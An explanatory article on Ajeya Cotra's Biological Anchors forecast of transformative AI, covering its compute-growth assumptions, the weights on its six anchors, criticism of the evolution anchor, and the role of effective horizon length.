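# Anchor weights and horizon length in the Biological Anchors forecast of transformative AI

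## How the report turned a compute estimate into a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the world at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (often shortened to "Bio Anchors"), compares the computation that training would need with the computation that brains and evolution have performed, then projects when an AI developer could pay for the training. Her median was about 2050, so she thought TAI was as likely to come before that year as to come later or never.

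The report is dated July 2020 and runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. It grew out of conversations with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though Cotra wrote that the conclusions were hers alone. She released it as a draft on 18 September 2020 in a LessWrong post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned in the post that many of the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key charts on social media. The draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

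Open Philanthropy wanted a date to help it decide what to fund. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more. Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021), in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that a good case for TAI within 10 to 20 years would justify moving money from other causes to AI risk. It would also justify more specific bets, because funders could guess which institutions and kinds of model would matter. If she had found no plausible path to TAI in the next 30 years, the organisation would have leaned towards slower work, such as programmes for high school students.

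### What the forecast measures

Cotra defined TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, because "as great as the Industrial Revolution" is too vague to calculate with. The world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years, so with TAI it would double roughly every two and a half. The definition doesn't specify the software's internal design, but for the calculation she pictured one large model, trained once, that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it.

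She measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Training AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Figures this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP is three OOMs more than AlphaStar's training took.

Cotra used the year in which enough compute becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year in which TAI arrives. TAI could arrive earlier if developers build it from a collection of specialised systems, or use clever programming instead of brute training. A lack of the data or simulated environments that training requires could also delay it, even if developers can afford the compute. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, summarised the draft in *Grokking bioanchors* and described the approach as a "soft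 upper bound" on the arrival date, since training one giant model is an unusually crude way to build TAI. Karnofsky notes in his own summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, that Cotra expected her model's forecasts to be too early for the next few years and too late for dates more than 50 years out.

Cotra recalled to Filan that in the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of computers, and predicted human-level AI for about the time when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. Their method gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the computation needed. A computer powerful enough to run a brain is no use without the right program, and training, which is the search for that program, takes vastly more computation than running it once.

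### The two halves of the model

The first half of the model estimates how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra gave a probability distribution instead of a single number. She built it from six hypotheses, called "anchors", each of which bases the requirement on a biological quantity, such as the computation a brain performs before adulthood. She weighted the six by how probable she found each one, and the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Three of the anchors differ only in effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience is needed during training to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse.

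Cotra set aside 10% of her probability for the possibility that the true compute requirement is higher than all six anchors, and assumed that in that case TAI would not arrive this century. She told Filan that she let this share shrink to 3% by 2100 to allow for a breakthrough.

The second half asks how much compute a developer can afford in each year. Three things change over time:

- algorithmic progress, which lowers the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance;
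- the price of compute, which sets how many FLOP a dollar buys;
- spending, the number of dollars a developer will put into the compute for one training run.

The report multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar to get the physical compute a developer can buy in a given year. It divides the 2020 compute requirement by the gain from better algorithms to get the requirement for that year. It then adds up the probabilities of all the requirements a developer could afford to get the probability that TAI is affordable by then. Repeating this for every year to 2100 produces a curve, and the median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

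### Three assumptions about growth

For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, to reach the same accuracy. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't aim directly at reducing its training compute before it exists, as they can with a well-defined test such as image classification, and because TAI might need progress on several partly separate problems at once. She settled on a halving roughly every two to three years, depending on the anchor, with the slowest rate (3.5 years) for the anchor that already implied the least training compute.

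Cotra used her own judgment to decide how much slower to go. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's numbers with those of other forecasters, reproduces passages from the draft's timeline calculation. In them, Cotra writes that there is "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any of the model's other three main components. She also assumed that the gains would run out after two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. She told Filan that she had "basically made up" these limits.

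The price of compute had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades. Cotra thought the recent trend was the better guide, but she was reluctant to extrapolate from ten years of data over a period several times as long, and an advisor pointed out that Nvidia's newest chip was a large improvement on the one before. She assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years. She also guessed that the next 80 years would bring half of the 12 orders of magnitude of improvement seen in the past 75, so in her forecast the price levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Hadshar quotes her description of these hardware forecasts as the numbers in the draft "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had neither read the semiconductor industry's own technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert.

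The spending estimate required the longest chain of guesses. Cotra expected a rapid scale-up to a $1 billion training run by 2025, so she started her long-run projection there. She then asked what a company might pay by 2040 if TAI seemed within reach. The largest technology firms held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and their market value was around ten times that. A firm might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, so a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars was conceivable. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take a good part of that, leaving about $100 billion for the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every two years.

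Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's US GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Once spending reaches the cap, it can rise only as fast as the economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She told Filan that critics had attacked the resulting ceiling of roughly a trillion dollars both as too high and as too low.

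The sources disagree about the doubling time for spending. Epoch AI and the draft's derivation both give two years, but Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the value in the model, and Cotra used 2.5 when she consulted her spreadsheet during the interview with Filan. Hadshar wrote in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* that she was "a bit confused" about where the 2.5 came from. A hundredfold rise over 15 years is a doubling every 2.3 years, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

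### What one order of magnitude costs in years

These rates make it possible to convert an error in the compute requirement into an error in the date. The arithmetic here is not Cotra's. It adds up her growth rates and ignores the gradual slowing that she built into algorithms and prices. With algorithmic halving set at 2.5 years, in the middle of the usual range, the doublings per year are:

1/2.5 (algorithms) + 1/2.5 (price) + 1/2 (spending) = 1.3

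A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so 1.3 doublings a year is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. If the compute requirement is ten times larger than expected, the date is about 2.6 years later, or about four years later once spending has reached the cap.

| Spending | Doublings a year, all three trends | OOMs a year | Years per extra OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 1.3 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
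| Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| At the cap, growing 3% a year | 0.84 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| Flat | 0.8 | 0.24 | 4.2 |

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would provide 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 7.4 OOMs short of a requirement of 10³⁴. If spending doubles every two years until it reaches the cap in the early 2040s, the gap closes in about 2045. For a requirement of 10³⁵, it closes in about 2049. Cotra's own curves start to flatten before they reach their limits, so her model would put both dates somewhat later.

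Under these limits, physical compute can grow by a little over nine OOMs between 2025 and 2100. Cheaper compute contributes six, and spending contributes a little over three as it rises from $1 billion to more than $1 trillion. Better algorithms add at most five more. If TAI needs much more than 10⁴¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it is unaffordable this century in the model.

### The resulting probabilities

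With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives about an 8% probability that TAI is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar gives 46% for 2050. The computed median is 2052, which, according to Epoch AI, Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the estimate had. Open Philanthropy had first asked about 2036, and Cotra's spreadsheet showed about 20% by that year when she opened it for Filan. Karnofsky summarised the findings more loosely, as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

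Strictly, these are probabilities that a developer could pay for the compute. Cotra treated them as a guide to when TAI would arrive, but made her own distribution somewhat wider to allow for the model being wrong. She thought this extra uncertainty was smaller than the uncertainty already in the model, most of which comes from the 22 orders of magnitude in the first half.

The median near 2050 rests on both data and judgment. For the second half of the forecast, Cotra started from data on image classifiers, chip prices and company balance sheets, then adjusted the rates by judgment and set the limits largely by guesswork. For the first half, she had estimates of the brain's computing power, but she had no past trend to help her choose between the anchors. That choice greatly affects the date, because at 2.6 years per order of magnitude, a range of 22 orders of magnitude corresponds to more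 than 55 years.

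## The six anchors and how their weights were set

For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra based the requirement on the total computation in a biological process. For the other four, she estimated how large a model would have to be and how much data it would need, then calculated the computation needed to train it. The table lists each anchor's weight and her median estimate in FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms.

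| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A roughly brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
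| Long-horizon network | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains' computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution; no TAI this century | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary gives somewhat different numbers, with weights of 15% for the short-horizon network and 20% for the long-horizon one, medians of 10³² and 10³⁷ for those two, and 10³³ for the genome anchor. The weights in the table come from Cotra's own text and match those that *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) lists for her. The network medians probably differ because of rounding. The typical horizons of the three network anchors are three OOMs apart, so their medians should be too. With the middle median at 3 × 10³⁴, the other two would be near 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷, and Cotra and Epoch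 AI seem to have rounded these in opposite directions.

### The lifetime and evolution anchors

A person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to grow from infancy to peak productivity. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a lifetime of learning comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar.

Cotra thought the true requirement would be well above this, even if a lifetime was the right thing to count. Models already needed far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like, which a model would have to learn or its designers would have to build in. Paul Christiano had briefly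 compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that they tended to be three to five OOMs worse on manufacturing cost. Cotra thought that training a model was more like manufacturing a brain than running one. She chose three OOMs, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, and this raised the median to 10²⁷. A later adjustment for what companies could already afford raised it to 10²⁸.

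Cotra found the lifetime anchor unlikely. It could be right if a model far smaller than the brain were enough for transformative AI and could learn from a few seconds of experience at a time, or if a brain-sized model needed vastly less data than existing trends suggested. She saw no strong reason to expect either.

For evolution, she multiplied three numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

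The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. The calculation uses nematodes, tiny worms of which 10²⁰ to 10²² are alive at any time. Cotra assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP per second; *C. elegans*, a well-studied nematode, has about 7,500 synapses. The seven billion people alive in 2020 performed nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. But the human population was very small for most of the past, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode.

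The lifetime and evolution totals are 17 orders of magnitude apart before any adjustment. Epoch AI illustrates the gap with the tree of life, where the evolution total covers every branch with neurons and the lifetime total covers only 32 years of one person's life, out of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

Cotra kept the median for the evolution anchor at 10⁴¹, although there were reasons to lower it. Natural populations were as large as their surroundings could support, which was probably far more animals than an efficient search for intelligence would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, and researchers could design cleaner ones. She kept the median there partly because she had omitted things that would raise it, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals with very few neurons. She called this an "easy fudge" and wrote that she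 had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She did skew the distribution towards lower values, to allow for a good chance that less computation would be enough.

### The network and genome anchors

The network anchors are less closely tied to biology. Epoch AI points out that they don't correspond to any biological process and suggests describing them as estimates of what it would take to train a model as good as the human brain.

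Cotra first estimated how much computation the model performs per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Her central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones.

Next she needed the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per input. She guessed that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. These ranges imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

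Larger models need more data. From theory and from experiments on existing models, she estimated that the number of data points rises roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. The training requirement is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

The effective horizon length is the subjective time each data point takes up, and it is the only term that differs between the three neural network anchors.

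For the genome anchor, she kept the same speed and the same rule for data, and set the horizon at one to 32 subjective years, but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than directly through all possible brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. A model with 400,000 times fewer parameters needs far fewer data points, so the median is more than four OOMs below the long-horizon network's.

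Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build a model with as few parameters as the genome anchor assumes. Each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per time step, and designing such a network might require knowing how the genome builds a brain. She found it more plausible that genome size could indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons, but she had evidence against the anchor even on this reading.

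The evidence came from a comparison with mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. Cotra considered training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, and assumed that it would need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. She estimated that training an ordinary network to do this would cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. If the number of data points depended on the size of the genome instead, training would cost only $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had made various attempts at this kind of learning by 2020 without much success, which would be surprising if it cost so little.

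### What was measured and what was chosen

Biologists have measured the size of the human genome and counted the synapses in *C. elegans*. They have rougher estimates of the number of nematodes and of how often synapses fire in the human brain.

The brain's computing power is much less certain, because it depends on how many operations a computer would need to reproduce what a synapse does. Cotra took her estimate from a report by Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. Ahuja and Schmidt note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that the estimates Carlsmith considered run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, a range of nearly ten orders of magnitude.

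The allowance for human designs being worse than natural ones came from analogies. David Schneider-Joseph objects, in a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, that most of these analogies had little to do with machine learning. Dialysis machines are less efficient than kidneys and solar panels are more efficient than leaves, but those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Cotra's model counts algorithmic progress from 2020, so if the starting figure isn't tied to that year, it's unclear when the count should begin.

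Hobbhahn thought the allowance went in the wrong direction. His best guess was that TAI would need about a third of the brain's computing power, while Cotra's was that it would need ten times the brain's. Brains have to work with little data and little energy, and he expected them to be larger than they would need to be if people could learn from as much data as a model can.

Cotra chose several other inputs with little to guide her. She called her division of horizon lengths into short, medium and long "somewhat arbitrary", since each range covers three orders of magnitude. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, she added a spread with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress.

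### Ruling out what companies could already afford

Some of these distributions gave a fair amount of probability to training runs that a company could already have paid for in 2020. Cotra thought it unlikely that so little compute would be enough for transformative AI, because companies would have spent much more than AlphaStar's $1 million if they had expected large profits. She called this an "efficient markets" argument, after the idea in finance that obvious opportunities for profit don't last long.

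Cotra ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the amount AlphaStar used. She scaled down the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷, most heavily at the low end, and left those above 10²⁷ unchanged. At 10²⁵, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, she kept about half the probability.

The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon network's. The other anchors each lost less than 5%. She then rescaled the distributions so that each added up to 100% again, which raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

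She also counted the cut against the lifetime anchor when she set its weight. This isn't double counting, because finding that much of what a hypothesis predicted is false both rules out those predictions and makes the hypothesis itself less likely. But she described the reduction as almost a factor of two, and losing 30% justifies a factor of only about 1.4. Since the anchor ended up with a weight of 5%, correcting this would change the weight by a couple of percentage points at most.

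Hobbhahn thought the whole adjustment was too severe. He wrote in 2022 that a model such as GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, could plausibly be transformative, though he didn't think this was the most likely outcome.

### Setting the weights from the top down

Each weight is Cotra's probability that an anchor describes the *smallest* amount of compute that would be enough. An anchor can therefore seem sound and still get a low weight, because a method that needs less compute might also work.

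Cotra started with the evolution anchor, which requires the most compute, and gave a 90% chance that training a transformative model would take no more compute than evolution used. She estimated that AlphaStar's training used less computation than our ancestors' brains performed in a single second. If researchers used compute no more efficiently than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. She also doubted that even experts could be confident that a training run on the scale of evolution would fail, because it was almost 20 orders of magnitude beyond anything affordable and they rarely thought about runs that large. She could see a case for giving "none of these" 25% instead of 10%, but not 50% or more.

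She then put an 80% chance on the long-horizon network, or something that needed less compute, being enough. She regarded that anchor as a cautious "naive default". It assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, with a design and data needs much like those of existing networks, and no shortcuts in training. TAI would need more compute than this only if existing training methods got stuck on inferior solutions, or if her estimates of the model's size or data needs were far too low. She could understand someone putting the chance that this much compute would be enough at a third, but not much lower.

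Within the 80%, she chose four weights directly. The lifetime anchor got 5%, the short-horizon network 20% and the genome anchor 10%, for a total of 35% on the three cheapest. She gave 30% to the medium-horizon network, which she thought most likely to be right because some combination of training shortcuts might bring a horizon of months down to hours or days. The other two weights came from subtraction:

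- long-horizon network: 80% − 35% − 30% = 15%
- evolution: 90% − 80% = 10%

The long-horizon weight depends on how likely Cotra thought it was that less compute would be enough. If she had given the medium-horizon network 35%, the long-horizon network would have fallen to 10%, even though nothing about that network had changed.

Cotra wrote that the division of the 90% among the anchors was more debatable than the 90% itself, and depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". Hobbhahn also left 10% for none of the anchors, but divided the rest differently. His best guess gave the lifetime anchor 10%, the short-horizon network 24%, the medium-horizon network 35% and the long-horizon network 17%. He cut evolution to 3% because existing training methods are much more efficient than evolutionary search, and models can learn from human knowledge instead of rediscovering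 much of what evolution had to discover. He cut the genome anchor to 1% because he saw no plausible way to convert bytes of DNA into neural network parameters.

### Criticism of the evolution anchor

The calculation behind the 10⁴¹ figure counts only neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that brains evolved in animals living in a complex world, and that anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate that world too. A program that learns Go by playing against itself also has to keep track of the board, which takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take a great deal. Sempere thought the error could be many orders of magnitude, but he didn't know how many.

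Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation needed to run two simulated worlds, both suggested by Sempere, for the whole of evolutionary history. Minecraft would need about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10²⁹, both negligible next to the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. But a single copy of Minecraft is not a plausible environment for 10²¹ animals. They spent about 20 hours looking for something better, but couldn't settle how detailed the world would have to be or how the computation would grow as more things in it interacted. They also realised that a minimal world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because it would replace what evolution actually took with a guess about what it might have taken.

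Cotra considered the computation needed to run training environments, but her formula has no term for it. Text and images take almost no computation to supply, and as she understood it, game-playing models used about as much computation as the games themselves. She saw no reason for environments' computation to grow faster than that of models, though she was less sure of this for training in a rich simulated world.

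One reader defended Cotra's estimate by noting that the evolution anchor already allows 10²⁵ FLOP for every simulated second. Adding 40% for the environment would barely change the total, and would provide the equivalent of a high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. But giving every nematode its own detailed surroundings could add about seven orders of magnitude. The size of Sempere's correction therefore depends largely on whether a simulation with crude surroundings for the worms could still produce intelligence, which nobody knows.

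In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger called Meandering Moose goes further, arguing that 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a true upper bound. He thinks counting neurons makes sense for a lifetime of learning, because the activity of neurons makes a person more capable. But evolution changes DNA and selects whole organisms, so he argues that a heart or a gut matters as much as a brain if it affects survival. He therefore counts the 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second. He gives the total as 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but his factors multiply to 10⁶⁰. He doesn't expect anyone to need that much, since researchers already have human brains to learn from.

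Ege Erdil approached the question through energy, in an estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt describe. He started from the energy that the Earth receives from the sun and the theoretical minimum that physics sets on the energy cost of computing. After rough deductions for inefficiency and for energy that evolution never used, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* gives this same number as Cotra's own, but hers was 10⁴¹.)

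Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy that a human body or brain uses per FLOP. People probably get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, so applying the human rate to all of the Earth's energy should give an upper bound. Their bounds were 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the brain, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. This supports her figure for the computation that animals performed, but it doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because simulating a physical process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge this and warn that converting energy into FLOP in this way "might be fundamentally flawed".

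Human intelligence may also have evolved through luck. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so it could have evolved much more easily on Earth than it would in a typical rerun of evolution. Erdil estimated that correcting for this would add at most six orders of magnitude. The correction might add nothing, because he also argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years. If they had depended on a very improbable step, that step would probably have come around 300 million years ago under the model he used.

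Even a large correction to the evolution estimate would change the forecast little through that anchor's own 10% weight. Meandering Moose reads Cotra's chart as giving the anchor only about a 50% chance of being affordable by 2100, so making it unaffordable this century would lower the probability of TAI by then by about five percentage points. But the evolution estimate also helps justify the 90% from which Cotra derived the other weights. If evolution took 10⁵⁰ FLOP, its success in producing intelligence would no longer be a reason to think that 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough. Cotra would have to rely on her other grounds, mainly how much models had achieved with far less compute.

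Jennifer Lin (2022) questions the 90% more directly in *a review of the bio anchors report*. Rerunning evolution requires a set of possible designs to search, and she argues that nobody knows how to specify one that contains a general intelligence and is practical to search. If the set contained no general intelligence, no amount of compute would find one. Brains have more complicated wiring than the networks of 2020, and their structure changes over a lifetime.

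In the comments on Lin's post, a reader who disagreed with her attributed the dispute to different priors. Lin thought it about 50% likely that the brain depends on some special design beyond the reach of current algorithms, Cotra thought it 10% likely, and the reader considered even 5% generous. Lin accepted this description and said she wanted more work on estimating the probability, because people who think it is high "may be basically unmoved" by the rest of Cotra's calculation.

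## Effective horizon length and the arguments over its value

The three network anchors differ only in effective horizon length, or how much experience each data point takes. When a language model predicts the next word, the training program can check the guess immediately, so every word is a data point. Someone learning to run a company may wait months or years to see whether a decision worked. A model learning from results like that would need months or years of subjective time for each data point.

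Cotra defined effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before anyone can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds. For a language model, one subjective second is three or four words, the number a person reads in a second. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that judges whether a sentence is true or false. Its horizon might be the length of the sentence, because its judgment can't be checked until it has processed the whole sentence.

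In her interview with Filan, Cotra described data points of increasing length. A data point could be a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a hard maths problem before looking up the answer. At the extreme, it could be an animal's whole life, where the only result is whether it reproduced.

Cotra's full definition of horizon length covers delay, sparse or unreliable feedback, the role of chance, and situations that are rare but important. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reproduces it. When she spoke to Filan, she used a narrower definition. Suppose an image classifier gets feedback on only half of its answers. It needs more images, but it can process them in parallel. Making a cup of coffee, however, takes several steps in sequence, and only the finished cup shows whether they went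 well.

Cotra gave horizon length its own term in the model because she expected it to keep growing as tasks became harder and more realistic. Models that played Atari games in 2015 looked roughly seven seconds ahead, while by 2020 the models for the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 looked minutes ahead. She was willing to assume that existing tasks were already about as noisy as future ones, but not that their sequences were already as long.

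Effective horizon length is a property of training. The task time horizon of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures how much human labour a model can replace at a set success rate.

### From a horizon to a compute requirement

Cotra's formula for the network anchors is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

- F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, with a central value of 10¹⁶.
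- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴.
- K and α convert the number of parameters into a number of data points. K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8.

With these values, K × Pᵅ comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two for every parameter. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon length. The table compares the results with the medians in Cotra's report.

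| Horizon | Formula (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | – |
| 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ (short) |
| 9 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ (medium) |
| 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ (long) |

The formula gives higher numbers than the report does. If Cotra rounded her short and long medians from about 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷, as seems likely, its results are about seven times higher in all three cases. She gave F, P, K and α each a probability distribution rather than a single value, which probably explains the difference, because the median of the combined result needn't equal the result of combining the medians.

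This matters most for α, because it is an exponent. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the number of data points by 28 for a model of this size. A larger α also requires a smaller K to fit the same existing models, so the central values of K and α may not describe the same curve. At the growth rates in Cotra's forecast, a factor of seven corresponds to about two years.

Later evidence suggested that α was too low. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the best amount of training data for a language model rises in direct proportion to its number of parameters, which makes α equal to 1. In a comment on the blogger nostalgebraist's post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton of OpenAI calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would therefore need ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated. Another commenter replied that the finding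 also gave a reason to lower the estimate, because it showed that developers had been training models inefficiently and could reach the same performance with less compute.

The choice of horizon has a much larger effect than either of these corrections. Lengthening it from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by more than 30 million.

### The three bands

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. She told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important input to get right, since it affects all six anchors, and that horizon length came second.

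She divided the possible values into three bands, one for each network anchor:

| Band | Range in subjective seconds | In everyday units | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10³ | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year |

Within each band, she treated every factor of ten as equally likely. The text of her report puts the lower end of the long band at 8.8 hours, which looks like a mistake. A band from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months, but she gives a median of one year, which fits a lower end of 10⁶ seconds.

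The short band starts close to the shortest horizons in existing training, and the long band extends past the time our ancestors took to grow up and have children. A scientist who works 2,000 hours on a project before finding out whether it succeeded has a horizon of about 7 × 10⁶ seconds, near the bottom of the long band. Cotra's weights on the three network anchors imply a median horizon of about five hours.

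### The case for long horizons

Cotra started by arguing that to make growth ten times faster within a few years, TAI would have to either take over a wide range of jobs almost at once or speed up research so much that another transformative technology soon followed. To replace workers, it would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. To do research, it would have to master unfamiliar fields with very little help, because human scientists couldn't keep up with it. In both cases, it would face problems that its training data didn't fully cover.

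Existing training methods, such as those used for AlphaStar and GPT-3, need far more experience than people do. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, slightly adjusts the model's parameters by the same simple rule after each batch of data, whereas people can reason about what a particular piece of information implies. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they would soon design a method that matched human learning.

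She thought they would more likely rely on meta-learning, which means training a model until it can learn new skills efficiently by itself. Gradient descent would still train the model, but the finished model would have its own, better way of learning.

Evolution may have produced human learning in a similar way. Mice, crows and octopuses can learn tricks that their ancestors never needed, and dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. Cotra inferred that natural selection had spent hundreds of millions of generations improving the way brains learn. A generation typically lasted months or years. If it takes about that long to tell which of two similar animals learns better, it might take as long to tell the same about two similar models.

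This argument doesn't depend on training being as wasteful as evolution, which is the assumption behind the evolution anchor. Gradient descent could need far fewer trials than evolution did and still need each trial to last a year.

Cotra thought long horizons could also help explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. She knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person more than a few minutes to learn, such as an unfamiliar video game. She thought the models might have been too small and the horizons too short. She estimated that training a model to learn new games would cost about $200 million, assuming a horizon of one hour.

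She called generation length a "naive" default. One weakness of comparing training to evolution is that researchers can test a model whenever they like, while evolution could only test animals by whether they survived and reproduced. The comparison makes a one-year horizon plausible but doesn't show that training requires one.

Cotra also described what training with such long horizons might look like. Developers could put many copies of a model into rich simulated worlds where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale with hide-and-seek, in which teams developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. Alternatively, a model could spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result.

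Training with a long horizon would be practical only if the model ran much faster than a person. Cotra told Filan that developers can often process data in very large batches, for example 100 million data points in 1,000 steps of 100,000 each. With a one-year horizon, those 1,000 steps would still have to run one after another, taking 1,000 subjective years. To finish in a year, the model would have to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

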